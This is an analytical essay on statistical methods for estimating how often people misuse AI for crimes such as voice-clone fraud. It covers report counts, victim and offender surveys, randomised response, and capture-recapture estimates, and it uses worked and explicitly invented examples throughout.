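Comparing companies by the number of reports they send to a hotline can be misleading. OpenAI submitted 75,000 AI-related reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025, more than any company except Amazon. It may have had more misuse or more users than its competitors, or it may have searched more thoroughly, since a company that never searched would have reported nothing.

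These records would be far more useful if companies published standardised counts every quarter. Using shared definitions, each company could report how many accounts it closed for each type of offence, along with how many accounts were active and any changes in its detection methods. It could also have reviewers examine a random sample of accounts, including some that its systems had not flagged.

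The random sample matters most, because it helps distinguish a rise in misuse from an improvement in detection. Suppose a company with 10 million accounts closes 300 for fraud in spring and 600 in summer, after installing a better detector. In each season, reviewers also check 100,000 random accounts by the same criteria and find 50 fraudsters, which implies about 5,000 across the service. The share of fraudsters the company caught therefore rose from about 6 to 12 percent, while misuse stayed about the same.

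Because of sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 3,600 to 6,400, so a moderate change would go unnoticed. Reviewers would also have to read the conversations of thousands of innocent users, which would require strict privacy rules, and they would still miss offenders who hide their purpose well. If companies shared their lists of known offenders, statisticians could use the overlap to estimate how many offenders no company had caught.

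Incident databases collect cases of harm involving AI, largely from news stories, so a journalist usually also has to find a case worth reporting before it is counted. The first grandparent scam using a cloned voice is more likely to make the news than the thousandth, so the number of entries can fall while the crime spreads. Investigators can use these databases to learn what kinds of misuse have occurred, but not to estimate how often.

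### What the counts can support

Records are good evidence that a type of misuse exists, since one well-documented case is enough. They can also provide a minimum count if someone has verified each case and removed duplicates. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom offenders directly victimised with AI-generated abuse imagery in 2024 and 2025, and the true number can hardly be lower. The FBI's 22,364 complaints are not a minimum count, because a complaint can be included without anyone confirming that the offender used AI.

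Trends are much harder to establish, because the chances that an incident is noticed, recognised, reported and coded must stay the same, or the investigator must measure how they changed. Analysts can check some of this by recoding a random sample of old complaints under the current rules, or by restricting the comparison to companies that searched and reported in the same way in both years. The published AI counts of the FBI and NCMEC do not yet allow either check, and the direction of the IWF's trend depends on the unit counted.

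A count of AI cases cannot establish misuse uplift without a counterfactual. To measure uplift, it is often more useful to count all offences of a given type than only those labelled as AI. In the invented country, AI raises successful grandparent frauds from 2,000 to 2,640 a year. If victims notice 80 percent of these and report a quarter of those they notice, and the police correctly code 80 percent of the reports as grandparent fraud, the recorded number rises from 320 to 422. This is the same 32 percent increase as in the actual number of frauds, and there are enough cases to detect it. The investigator still needs a counterfactual and stable rates of noticing, reporting and coding, but nobody has to recognise that the voice was cloned.

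## Asking victims and offenders

Most fraud victims never file a federal complaint, so researchers may learn more by asking people directly. But the results depend on what victims and offenders remember and are willing to say, and when an offence is rare, a few false reports can outnumber the true ones.

### Counting victims who never complained

For *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup asked 5,173 American adults whether a scammer had tricked them out of money in 2025. About 6 percent said yes, which implies some 15 million victims. Gallup had recruited its panel mainly by dialling random phone numbers, so it could reach victims who had not reported the scam to anyone.

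Respondents also described scams on other members of their household. In 55 percent of all these cases the victim had told a bank, but in only 13 percent had the victim told federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection. Victims reported to these federal agencies in 20 percent of cases with losses of \$2,000 or more and in 3 percent of cases with losses under \$125. If AI mainly makes small scams cheaper to run, federal complaint data will miss most of the resulting increase in scams.

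A survey from before generative AI was in wide use could provide a baseline. Breen, Herley and Redmiles (2022), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of Cybercrime Against Individuals*, surveyed 11,953 people in the United States. According to Lukosiute and colleagues, the interviews took place in summer 2020 and covered six crimes, described in plain language, including extortion and non-delivery of goods. Researchers could ask the same questions again today, but the comparison would leave out investment fraud, which was not among the six.

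The questions have to stay the same because definitions greatly affect the count. Pew Research Center found in April 2025 that 73 percent of American adults had experienced some kind of online scam or attack. Gallup's figure is 6 percent because it counts only people who lost money to a scammer within one year. Among the same respondents, 24 percent had lost money this way at some point in their adult lives.

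Survey respondents forget small losses and misdate events. Someone asked in January 2026 about the previous year may include a scam from November 2024. Interviewing the same people every six months helps, because the interviewer can exclude incidents that a respondent reported last time.

Victims may also be more willing than others to take part in a survey. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, Florêncio and Herley (2016) give an example in which half of all victims respond but only a tenth of everyone else does, so the survey overestimates the share of victims about fivefold. They suspect this happened in a 2007 phishing survey that put the share of victims ten times higher than estimates made without surveys. Adjusting the sample for age, sex and education does not remove this error. Inviting people to a survey "about AI scams" would probably increase the error, so investigators should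 describe the topic more broadly.

### Why a handful of answers can decide the loss total

Losses are harder to estimate from a survey than the number of victims. If 1,000 respondents represent 200 million people, each dollar a respondent reports adds \$200,000 to the national estimate. Florêncio and Herley point out that one person who claims to have lost \$50,000 would add \$10 billion.

In 2006 the FTC surveyed about 4,900 people on identity theft and estimated total losses at \$15.6 billion. It excluded two respondents whose answers would have added \$37.3 billion. The agency's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were \$47 billion and \$54 billion. Taken at face value, the three estimates would mean that losses fell by two thirds in two years and then more than tripled in the next two.

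Exaggerated and understated losses do not cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero but there is no limit on how large a loss they can report. The resulting error can be large. In surveys of sexual behaviour, men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male partners, although the two averages must be equal in a closed population with as many men as women. The gap almost disappears among the 90 percent of respondents who report fewer than 20 partners, so a few men who report very high numbers account for most of it.

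Florêncio and Herley recommend comparing the mean loss with the median, the loss of the victim in the middle. The ratio of mean to median is about 4 for American household wealth, and they consider surveys with higher ratios unreliable unless the samples are impractically large. In the Gallup survey, the mean was \$5,578 and the median \$500, a ratio of 11. Gallup's estimate of total losses is \$68 billion, with a 95 percent interval from \$33 billion to \$114 billion. Each respondent represents about 52,000 adults, so a single invented loss of \$100,000 would add more than \$5 billion to the estimate.

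With intervals this wide, two such surveys could reliably detect a change in total losses only if losses more than doubled. They could detect a much smaller rise in the share of adults who fell victim, from 5.8 percent to about 7.4 percent. An investigator looking for the effect of AI should therefore use the number of victims as the main outcome. Capping each loss, for example at \$10,000, would make the loss estimates steadier, but it would hide any effect of AI on the largest frauds.

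### Why surveys overcount rare events

False positives cause a different problem, which larger samples do not solve. Suppose 0.1 percent of adults were victims of a certain crime last year and all of them say so. If 1 percent of the other adults wrongly say yes, the survey's estimate will be about 1.1 percent, eleven times the true rate. In a sample of 10,000, there would be about 100 false reports and 10 true ones.

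Such a survey is also nearly useless for measuring change. If the crime doubled, the measured rate would rise only from 1.10 to 1.20 percent. If the crime stayed the same but news coverage raised the share of wrong answers from 1 to 1.2 percent, the measured rate would rise further, to 1.30 percent.

The best-known dispute over this problem is about how often Americans use guns to defend themselves. The criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz surveyed 4,977 people, about 66 of whom (1.33 percent) reported doing so in the past year. That rate implies about 2.5 million defensive uses a year nationwide. The government's National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks crime victims what they did to protect themselves, yields an estimate of about 108,000.

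*Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use*, from the Harvard Injury Control Research Center, summarises David Hemenway's argument that the higher figure came from false positives. In one of his examples, there are 64 false reports and only two true ones. Hemenway also pointed out that the survey that produced the higher figure implied more defensive gun uses during burglaries than the government survey's total for burglaries of occupied homes.

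Kleck and Gertz (1997), in *The Illegitimacy of One-Sided Speculation*, replied that Hemenway had shown that false positives could outnumber true reports, but not that they did. To count as a defensive gun user, a respondent had to answer as many as 19 questions consistently, and a supervisor called each one back. Someone who wanted to hide a real incident only had to say "no", and many had reason to, because they had been carrying or keeping the gun illegally. Kleck and Gertz argued that the government survey misses many incidents for the same reason, so it cannot serve as an upper limit.

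Kleck and Gertz offered a counterexample, a hypothetical survey of 5,000 people. Of the 96 who really used a gun defensively, 48 deny it, while 10 other people falsely claim to have done so. The survey's estimate is therefore 1.16 percent (Kleck and Gertz give 1.32, which does not match their counts), below the true rate of 1.92 percent. They also cited a second national survey, which estimated 2.45 million defensive gun uses. This is weak support because Kleck had written most of that survey's questionnaire, and surveys that share a method can repeat the same error.

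The two sides' examples differ mainly in how common they assume the behaviour to be. A survey overcounts when

share of others who wrongly say yes × (1 − true rate) > share of true cases who say no × true rate

If half of the people who had the experience say they didn't, as in Kleck and Gertz's example, a survey with a true rate of 2 percent overcounts only when more than 1 percent of the other respondents wrongly say yes. At a true rate of 0.1 percent, that threshold falls to one in 2,000. *Defensive Gun Uses*, an analysis of a national telephone survey, also concludes that a small share of false reports can produce a large overestimate, even if nobody who actually used a gun defensively reports it.

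Most serious AI misuse is rare enough for Hemenway's concern to apply, so follow-up questions like those of Kleck and Gertz are essential. If they cut wrong answers from 1 percent to 0.05 percent, the crime with a true rate of 0.1 percent would appear to have a rate of 0.15 percent. Investigators can also ask permission to check a sample of reported losses against bank records.

Comparing survey answers with official records can reveal errors too. In the Gallup survey, victims had reported about 7 percent of scams to federal law enforcement. At that rate, 15 million victims would have made about a million reports. According to Lukosiute and colleagues, the FBI's complaint centre received only about 256,000 complaints involving a loss in 2024. Kleck and Gertz's objection does not apply here, because these victims say they did report the crime. Some may have gone to another federal agency or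 confused the local police with the FBI, and the 7 percent figure is based on only about 33 scams. But the gap may also mean that the survey overcounts victims.

### What victims can say about AI

Victims surveyed by Gallup reported AI or a deepfake (an AI-made imitation of a real person's face or voice) in 12 percent of the scams. Of the FBI's 2025 complaints, 2.2 percent were labelled as AI related. Gallup asked every victim about AI, which may explain part of the difference. Gallup also warns that victims may not be able to detect AI.

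Asking people about their fears avoids this difficulty but measures only perceived risk. Voce, Voce and Morgan (2026), in *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes*, analysed the answers of 6,292 Australian internet users from mid-2024. About half worried about falling victim to a crime involving AI, and 19 percent thought it likely within 12 months. These figures could help a government plan a public information campaign, but they are not evidence of how many Australians had been victims. A frightening news story could raise them without any change in crime.

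Respondents were often unsure even about general trends. Depending on the type of misuse, between 18 and 32 percent did not know or would not say whether it was common in Australia. They were especially unsure about AI-generated sexual images of children, an offence most people never see.

It is better to ask victims what they saw and heard. A victim of grandparent fraud can say whether the caller sounded like a particular grandchild, answered unexpected questions without a pause, or knew the name of the family dog. Investigators can then estimate how many callers used AI, provided they know how often victims give the same answers when the caller did not use it.

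In an invented example, researchers play recordings to volunteers. Of those who hear a cloned voice, 70 percent say it sounded exactly like the relative, compared with 20 percent of those who hear a human impersonator. If 54 percent of real victims describe the caller that way, the share who heard a clone is (54 − 20) ÷ (70 − 20), or 68 percent. That matches the invented country, where 1,800 of 2,640 successful frauds involved a clone.

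The weak point is the two rates from the listening test. Real victims were frightened and had all been convinced by the voice, so more of them than of the test's listeners may describe even an impersonator's voice as exactly right. The investigator would then overestimate the share of clones. Researchers would also have to repeat the test as cloning improves.

Measuring the misuse uplift still requires the total number of grandparent frauds, which a general survey is too small to track. If the invented country has 10 million adults, the 2,000 frauds a year without AI affect 0.02 percent of them. Finding the 178 frauds needed to detect the rise to 2,640 means interviewing about 890,000 people before the change and the same number afterwards.

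### Asking offenders directly

Offenders know whether they used AI, so a self-report survey, which asks people about their own offences, avoids the problem of detection. But they may not admit using it. Most of the evidence Kleck and Gertz collected on whether people answer such questions truthfully concerns illegal drugs, because researchers can check the answers against hair or urine tests.

In one study of 114 people under arrest, hair tests showed that 85 had used cocaine, but 61 of them denied it. In a group of arrested juveniles, 57 percent tested positive and 7 percent admitted use. Among young people released from jail, 67 percent tested positive and 23 percent admitted use. Kleck and Gertz conclude that people hide illegal behaviour far more often than they invent it, and note that none of the 114 arrestees falsely claimed to have used cocaine.

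These studies are convincing about denial but provide little evidence about false claims. Only the 29 arrestees who tested negative could have made a false claim. By the rule of three, finding none among 29 is consistent with a rate of up to about 10 percent. A rate of 1 percent would probably go unnoticed in such a study, yet in a survey of a crime that one person in 1,000 commits, it would produce about ten false claims for every true one.

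If fraudsters admitted using AI as rarely as the arrestees admitted using cocaine (24 in 85), the true number of fraudsters using AI would be about three and a half times the reported number. An investigator should not simply multiply by that factor, because people may find it easier to admit to using a chatbot than to using cocaine. People could also become less willing to admit AI misuse after a well-publicised prosecution, which would look like a drop in misuse.

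Interviews with known offenders avoid the problem of rarity, since every respondent has committed the offence. The interviewer can go through the respondent's most recent fraud step by step rather than ask whether AI "helped". The questions can cover how they chose the victim, what tools they used, how long each stage took and how they did the same work before they had AI. In the invented country, established fraudsters might report that they now make 600 calls a year instead of 500, which would give an estimate of one of the four links between a tool and a loss.

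The hundred or so fraudsters in the invented country who started because of AI have no earlier fraud to compare with what they do now. The interviewer can ask whether they would have started without it, but they can only guess, and they may prefer to blame the tool. Interviews also leave out people who gave up fraud because banks' AI systems kept blocking them. Prisoners are the easiest offenders to find, but they all got caught, and AI may have made other offenders harder to catch.

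Workers in large fraud operations may be able to report results as well as habits. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed estimates of scam revenue based on scammers' own accounts of their earnings, some of them from reports on human trafficking. People who have escaped from compounds where gangs forced them to run scams could describe how many victims each worker handled before and after the gang introduced AI. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest monitoring such changes in the workforce as a sign of AI's effect. An operation might employ fewer people while defrauding more people, so interviewers should ask about both staff numbers and revenue.

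Researchers also have to protect the people they interview. Before the interview, they should explain what they may have to report to the authorities, and they should avoid collecting names or details of planned crimes. Fraudsters who fear arrest will either refuse to talk or give the safest answer.

### Questions that hide the answer

Survey researchers have developed techniques that let people answer truthfully without revealing for certain whether they have done what the survey asks about. Stanley Warner proposed the first, randomised response, in 1965. In a survey about AI fraud, the respondent would spin a pointer that the interviewer cannot see. The pointer has a 0.7 probability of landing on "I have used AI to cheat someone out of money" and a 0.3 probability of landing on "I have never used AI to cheat someone out of money". The respondent answers only "true" or "false".

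The interviewer doesn't know which statement the answer refers to, but can work out the rate for the whole group. Let p be the chance of the sensitive statement, λ the share of respondents who answer "true" and π the share who have committed the offence. Then:

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If nobody has committed the offence, 30 percent will answer "true". If 1 percent have, 30.4 percent will. The whole estimate depends on that difference of 0.4 points, which chance can easily hide. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is:

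√(λ(1 − λ) / n) / (2p − 1)

With 2,000 respondents, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, more than twice the rate being estimated. About a third of such surveys would produce a negative estimate. Reducing the standard error to 0.25 points would take more than 200,000 respondents.

The crosswise model doesn't need the pointer. Respondents read two statements, a sensitive one and a harmless one with a known probability of being true, such as "My mother was born in January, February or March". They say only whether their answers to the two statements are the same or different. Warner's formula still applies, with p as the probability that the harmless statement is true (about 0.25) and λ as the share who say "the same". Respondents can complete the questionnaire online, and neither answer is an obvious admission.

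In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group reads four harmless statements, and the other reads the same four plus a fifth saying that they have committed the offence. Respondents report only how many of the statements are true of them. If the groups average 2.00 and 2.01, about 1 percent of people have committed the offence. A respondent who answers "five" reveals the offence, so researchers choose harmless statements that are unlikely to all apply to the same person.

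The table compares the techniques for an offence that 1 percent of people have committed, assuming that everyone answers truthfully and follows the instructions. For the list experiment, each harmless statement is also assumed to be true of half the respondents, independently of the other statements.

| Technique | Standard error with 2,000 people | People needed for a standard error of 0.25 points |
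|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.2 points | 1,600 |
| Randomised response, p = 0.7 | 2.6 points | 212,000 |
| Crosswise model, p = 0.25 | 1.9 points | 122,000 |
| List experiment, four harmless statements | 4.5 points | 643,000 |

A direct question gives a far more precise estimate than the other techniques, but it measures only what people are willing to admit. If 72 percent of offenders deny the offence, as in the study of arrestees, a direct survey will find a rate of about 0.3 percent however many people it includes. The other techniques are worth using only if they persuade many more people to tell the truth and the behaviour is common enough to measure.

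They also create false positives of their own. Some respondents misunderstand the instructions or click at random to finish sooner. In randomised response and the crosswise model, such people push the estimate towards 50 percent:

estimated rate = (1 − r) × true rate + r × 50 percent

where r is the share who answer at random. If 5 percent do, a true rate of 1 percent becomes about 3.5 percent. A behaviour that nobody had engaged in would still appear to have a rate of 2.5 percent.

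Researchers cannot assume that the technique with the highest estimate gets the most honest answers. If a direct question finds that 0.5 percent of people have used AI for fraud and the crosswise model finds 3.5 percent, the higher figure may reflect more honest answers or more careless ones. Researchers can check by also asking about something nobody can have done, such as using an AI program that does not exist. If the crosswise model gives a rate of 2.5 percent for that program, its estimate for fraud is probably too high by a similar amount.

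A stronger test uses people whose true answer is already known, as the drug studies did. Researchers could ask people with a fraud conviction whether they have committed fraud, and compare how many admit it under each technique. They would also need a large group of people known not to have committed fraud, because a study of convicted offenders alone can measure false denials but not false admissions.

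### Which misuses are common enough

In the Australian survey by Voce and colleagues, 22 percent of respondents said they had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT in the previous 12 months, but only 3.2 percent said they had used deepfake or face-swapping technology for any purpose. If those answers were truthful, the share who had used deepfakes to harm someone was lower still, probably too low for randomised response. The figures are for 2024, and use may have grown considerably since.

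Ordinary dishonesty with a chatbot is a better subject. Many people could use one to cheat in a course, write fake reviews or forge a receipt for an expense claim. If 20 percent of students cheat, randomised response with 2,000 students has a standard error of 2.7 points, which is small enough to tell 20 percent from 10. Random answers also distort the estimate less at that level. If 5 percent of students answer at random, the estimate rises only to 21.5 percent.

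How well surveys can measure serious crime depends on the offence. Victim surveys can track fraud as a whole, because several percent of adults lose money to it every year, and business surveys can track the cyberattacks that companies notice. Hardly anyone will admit to possessing sexual abuse imagery, and young children who appear in it may not know that it exists. People who have read AI-written propaganda generally cannot tell an interviewer that they have. Terrorists planning a mass-casualty attack are so few that false admissions would outnumber true ones in any survey of the public.

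A survey of AI misuse should also ask about the same behaviour without AI. Suppose 15 percent of students at a university cheated before chatbots arrived. Now 22 percent cheat, and 20 percent of all students cheat using AI. Asking only about AI would suggest that it increased cheating by 20 percentage points, although total cheating rose by 7. Detecting that rise with randomised response would take about 4,700 students in each survey year, and the university would need to have asked the same question before chatbots arrived.

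## Estimating how many offenders go unseen

Active fraudsters are a hidden population, meaning researchers have no complete list of them to sample from. Surveys of the public rarely reach them, but police forces, banks and AI companies each know of some. Researchers can use the overlap between these partial lists to help estimate how many offenders appear on none of them. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish.

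### Two lists and their overlap

Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery*, explains the idea with fish in a pond. Someone catches 100 fish, marks them, puts them back and later catches another 100. If 20 of the second catch are marked, about a fifth of all the fish are marked, so the pond holds about 500.

In an invented example, two AI providers ban people for fraud in the same year. One bans 400 people, the other bans 300, and 24 people are on both lists. The first provider therefore caught 8 percent of the people on the second provider's list. If it caught the same share of all misusers, its 400 bans are 8 percent of the total:

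total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 400 × 300 ÷ 24 = 5,000

The two lists together name 676 people, so both providers would have missed more than 4,300 misusers. Because the overlap is small, the estimate has a wide 95 percent interval, from about 3,400 to 7,300, even when it accounts only for random error. A small overlap also makes the formula slightly overestimate the total on average. Chapman's correction adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, which gives 4,827. Zult (2025) extends this correction to any number of lists.

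The formula depends on four assumptions. In each row of the table, one of them fails, while the lengths of the lists and the true number of active misusers (5,000) stay the same.

| Assumption | How it fails | Overlap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed population: the same people are active throughout | Between the two lists, half of the misusers quit and newcomers replace them | 12 | 10,000 |
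| Correct matching | The providers fail to recognise a quarter of the people they have in common | 18 | 6,667 |
| Independent lists: a ban by one provider does not affect the chance of a ban by the other | Banned users move to the second provider | 48 | 2,500 |
| Equal chance of being caught | 1,000 careless misusers are much easier to catch than 4,000 careful ones | 68 | 1,765 |

Bans are likely to break the independence assumption, because someone who loses one AI account has a reason to open another elsewhere. When appearing on one list makes a person more likely to appear on the other, the two-list estimate is too low (Böhning and van der Heijden, 2015). If bans double the overlap between the lists, for example, the estimate falls by half.

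In the last row, the first provider catches 30 percent of the careless misusers and 2.5 percent of the careful ones, and the second catches 22 and 2 percent. Of the 68 people on both lists, 66 are careless. The formula's estimate therefore includes mostly careless people and leaves out most of the careful ones.

This bias disappears if at least one of the lists gives everybody the same chance of appearing on it. Statisticians can sometimes come close to that. To estimate how many people the 2011 British census had missed, they ran a separate survey and checked how many of its respondents the census had counted. Nobody can survey fraudsters in this way, so researchers usually look for more lists.

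### What a third list adds

Suppose that banned users did move and the overlap is 48. A third provider has banned 1,250 misusers, and all three compare their lists.

| | On both of the first two lists | Only on the first | Only on the second | On neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned by the third provider | 12 | 88 | 63 | 1,087 |
| Not banned by the third provider | 36 | 264 | 189 | unknown |

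The top row is complete, so it shows how far the first two lists depend on each other. If they were independent, 88 × 63 ÷ 12 = 462 people in that row would be on neither list. The actual number is 1,087, or 2.35 times as many. In the bottom row, if the lists were independent, 264 × 189 ÷ 36 = 1,386 people would be unseen. Multiplying by the same factor gives 3,261, and adding the 1,739 people the providers know brings the total back to 5,000.

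Log-linear models extend this reasoning to any number of lists, an approach known as multiple systems estimation. For each combination of lists, the usual model is:

log(expected number of people) = constant + a term for each list in the combination + a term for each pair of lists in it

A positive pair term means people on one list are more likely to be on the other. For people on no list, only the constant remains, so the model's estimate of how many people are unseen is e raised to that constant.

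The weak point is the step from the top row to the bottom one, which assumes that the first two lists are as closely related among people the third provider missed as among those it caught (statisticians call this "no three-way interaction"). If the two lists were unrelated in the bottom row, the true total would be 3,125, but the providers' records would be the same. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, stress that every estimate of this kind needs some assumption that cannot be tested with the data. Manrique-Vallier, Price and Gohdes (2012), in *Multiple Systems Estimation Techniques for Estimating Casualties in Armed Conflicts*, found that more lists allow weaker assumptions but make it harder to work out what happens when one fails.

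### The dispute over modern slavery

The best-known recent use of the method in crime policy shows how much the estimate depends on these choices. In 2013 British agencies knew of 2,744 potential victims of modern slavery, which includes forced labour and sexual exploitation. Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, sorted them into five lists by who had reported them. Only 221 people were on more than one list, and only seven on more than two.

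Applying the two-list formula to different pairs of these lists gives wildly different totals:

| Pair of lists | First list | Second list | Overlap | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local authorities and charities | 94 | 567 | 18 | 2,961 |
| Police and government agencies | 1,169 | 807 | 81 | 11,647 |
| General public and police | 336 | 1,169 | 11 | 35,708 |

Local authorities may refer victims to charities, which would inflate the overlap between their lists. Reports from the public often lack details, so analysts may fail to match them to records on other lists. Silverman's log-linear model included terms for six of the ten pairs of lists and gave a total of about 11,300 victims, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 10,000 to 13,000. The British government used this range when preparing the Modern Slavery Act of 2015.

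In *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2019), Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues objected that the interval was far too narrow. Silverman's procedure had used the data to choose which pair terms to include, then calculated the interval without allowing for uncertainty in that choice. Whitehead and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial data sets that resembled the British one but had a known number of unseen victims. The procedure's 95 percent intervals contained the true number in only 39 percent of these data sets. Intervals from a model with all ten pair terms contained it in 94 percent, but that model's interval for the real data ran from about 6,200 to 20,800.

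They also questioned the assumption that there are no three-way interactions. Another standard procedure for choosing terms included two such interactions and produced an estimate of 5,552 victims, with an interval from 4,407 to 7,485 that does not overlap with Silverman's.

Defenders of the method replied that the artificial data should have left out the pair terms that Silverman's procedure had found negligible. The critics, Whitehead and colleagues, answered in *Response to "Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation"* (2020) that a sound method should work whatever the truth is. They conceded that a newer technique, which repeats the choice of model on resampled data, was more promising. In one test, its 95 percent intervals contained the true value 90 percent of the time. But they saw no way to deal with three-way interactions, which they did not know how to explain to non-statisticians,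 let alone justify.

Silverman's own re-analysis, *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery* (2020), supports part of the criticism. Two other established methods put the UK total at about 22,000 or 23,000, but both estimates fell to about 12,000 without the hard-to-match reports from the public. In Dutch data, merging the two smallest of six lists raised one estimate from about 60,000 to 146,000. A new method designed to be more stable gave 11,000 to 14,000 for the UK, close to the original range. That stability is reassuring, but the estimate can still be wrong if the method's untestable assumption is false.

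Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, tested such models against known totals by treating one list at a time as the whole population. For example, local authorities knew of 94 victims, 40 of whom were also on other lists, so a good model should be able to estimate the total of 94 from how the other lists overlap among those 40. Across ten usable tests, the best method's estimates were about 16 percent too low on average, and its intervals contained the true number about 90 percent of the time.

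These results are encouraging, but they come from people whom at least one organisation had found. Victims whom no one ever notices may be very different. Binette and Steorts calculated that when most people are unseen, fairly modest differences in how easily people are noticed can cut an estimate to half the true number. They also calculated that using six lists instead of three hardly helps.

The Office for National Statistics said in *Modern slavery in the UK* (2020) that no available method could accurately count the victims. It also advised against repeating the 2014 method, as Whitehead and colleagues note. Researchers who conducted a later review disagree, and in Policing Insight they rank multiple systems estimation among the best methods available, alongside carefully designed surveys.

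Reasonable analyses of the same 2,744 cases thus give estimates from about 5,500 to 23,000 victims. A government can learn from such uncertain estimates that it does not know about most victims, but it cannot use them to detect a rise of 10% or even 50%. Whitehead and colleagues prefer to track the known cases directly. But known cases can rise because of more exploitation or more detection, and the count alone does not show which. British referrals of potential victims, for example, rose from 19,117 in 2024 to 23,411 in 2025, according to Hope for Justice's *Number of modern slavery victims in the UK reaches record high* (2026).

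### One list that catches some people repeatedly

An investigator with only one list of offenders can use how often each person appears on it to estimate how many offenders are missing. If most people on the list appear once and very few appear twice, the list has probably missed many others.

Suppose everyone is caught at the same average rate λ, and one capture does not affect the next. The numbers of people caught zero times, once and twice are then in the proportion 1 : λ : λ²/2. Call these numbers f₀, f₁ and f₂. The unknown rate cancels out:

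f₀ = f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

Anne Chao showed that this formula gives a minimum when some people are easier to catch than others. In an invented example, an AI company catches 300 malicious actors once, 50 twice and 10 three or more times. The estimated minimum number it never caught is 300² ÷ (2 × 50) = 900, which brings the total to 1,260.

Daniel Zelterman's estimator also relies on the actors caught once or twice, because they are probably more like the unseen actors than those caught many times are. It estimates λ as 2 × 50 ÷ 300, or one third. At that rate, 28.3 percent of actors would be caught at least once, so the estimated total is the 360 known actors divided by 0.283, or about 1,270.

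*Estimating the Size of a Criminal Population from Police Records* (van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Houwelingen, 2003) applied a related model to illegal gun owners in five of the 25 Dutch police regions. In 1998 and 1999, police there caught 2,561 people once, 72 twice and five three times. Chao's formula would give about 48,000 owners. The paper's model let the rate at which owners were caught depend on age, sex, region and criminal record. It estimated 62,722 owners, with a 95 percent interval from 43,973 to 81,471. By that estimate, police had caught about one owner in 24.

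Because so few people were caught twice, small errors in the records affect the estimate. If ten of the 72 repeat offenders were clerical duplicates, Chao's estimate would rise from 48,000 to 56,000. Van der Heijden and colleagues had to remove many double entries before using the police files.

An arrest can also change the chance of another. Police may watch a known gun owner more closely, which makes the estimate too low. If the owner goes to prison or gives up guns, repeat arrests become rarer and the estimate is too high. AI bans can bias the estimate in the same way. Chao's figure is a minimum only if bans don't discourage people from returning, because each banned user who gives up makes the unseen population look larger.

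The method also cannot count people who have no chance of being caught. Van der Heijden and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps a gun safely buried at home, and argue that this person poses little threat. That argument does not apply to AI, because a fraudster who runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer can do great harm without appearing in an AI company's records.

### Asking people about their acquaintances

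The network scale-up method asks ordinary people how many offenders they know. Nobody has to confess to anything, and each interview covers hundreds of acquaintances. The estimate is:

number of offenders = population × offenders whom respondents know ÷ all people whom respondents know

The invented country has 10 million adults, of whom 1,100 commit grandparent fraud. A survey of 2,000 adults would probably include none of them. But if each respondent knows 300 people, the survey covers 600,000 acquaintances, who should include about 66 fraudsters. Scaling up to the whole adult population gives an estimate of 66 ÷ 600,000 × 10 million = 1,100 fraudsters.

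Few people can say how many others they know, so researchers ask respondents how many people they know in groups of known size. If nurses make up 0.5 percent of the country and the average respondent knows 1.5 nurses, then the average respondent knows about 300 people.

The main source of bias is that people hide their crimes from their acquaintances. If only one acquaintance in ten knows about the fraud, the estimate falls to 110. Offenders may also know fewer people than average, or mix mainly with one another, so that a survey of the public rarely reaches anyone close to them. False suspicions raise the estimate, by 667 if one respondent in 50 wrongly names an acquaintance as a fraudster. Respondents are even less likely to know whether an acquaintance uses AI to commit fraud, so the method suits fraud in general better than AI fraud.

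Respondent-driven sampling recruits offenders through other offenders. Researchers interview a few offenders they already know and give each a small number of coupons to pass on to others. They pay participants for each interview and each successful referral. After several rounds, the sample depends less on the people they started with.

Well-connected offenders receive more coupons, so researchers give them less weight. Suppose an investigator interviews 100 fraudsters. Of these, 60 know 30 other fraudsters each, and 80 percent of those 60 use AI. The remaining 40 interviewees know ten each, and 40 percent of those 40 use AI. The raw share of AI users is 64 percent. Weighting each interviewee by one divided by the number of fraudsters they know lowers the estimate to 53 percent.

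The correction fails if people misstate how many offenders they know or pass coupons only to members of their own gang. It also cannot account for offenders whom no other offender knows, such as someone who makes sexual abuse imagery alone at home. Payment attracts impostors, and one impostor can collect it online under several names.

Respondent-driven sampling alone estimates the share of offenders who do something, but combining it with a list can also provide an estimate of how many offenders there are. If one provider has banned 400 misusers, and 8 percent of a sample of misusers report a ban by that provider, the estimated total is 400 ÷ 0.08, or 5,000. This is capture-recapture again, with the sample as the second list.

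### Applying the method to AI companies' records

AI companies could produce the lists, but matching them would be difficult. Two companies can recognise the same person only if both hold an identifier such as a phone number, payment card or device signature. Fraudsters often use false names and disposable numbers, so the companies would miss many matches and the estimate would be too high. Vincent (2020) discusses techniques for matching records without a unique identifier. An investigator could test these techniques on accounts whose owners are known from court cases, then correct the overlap for the share of matches missed.

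The lists name people who have not been convicted, and some of the bans will be mistakes, so companies would need to count the overlap without revealing the names. They could let a trusted outsider do the matching, as Silverman reports for slavery data, or use private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two parties find the entries they share without disclosing the rest. Scrambling phone numbers with a public formula would not protect them, because anyone could scramble every possible number and compare the results.

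The companies also need a rule for when several accounts count as one offender. In the example of Chao's estimate, 50 offenders were caught twice. If the company fails to recognise ten of them when they return with new accounts, it records 20 more offenders caught once, and the estimate rises from 1,260 to 1,650. Gangs also complicate the count, because ten workers may share one account. For fraud and propaganda, it may be better to count operations than people, provided that every company defines an operation the same way.

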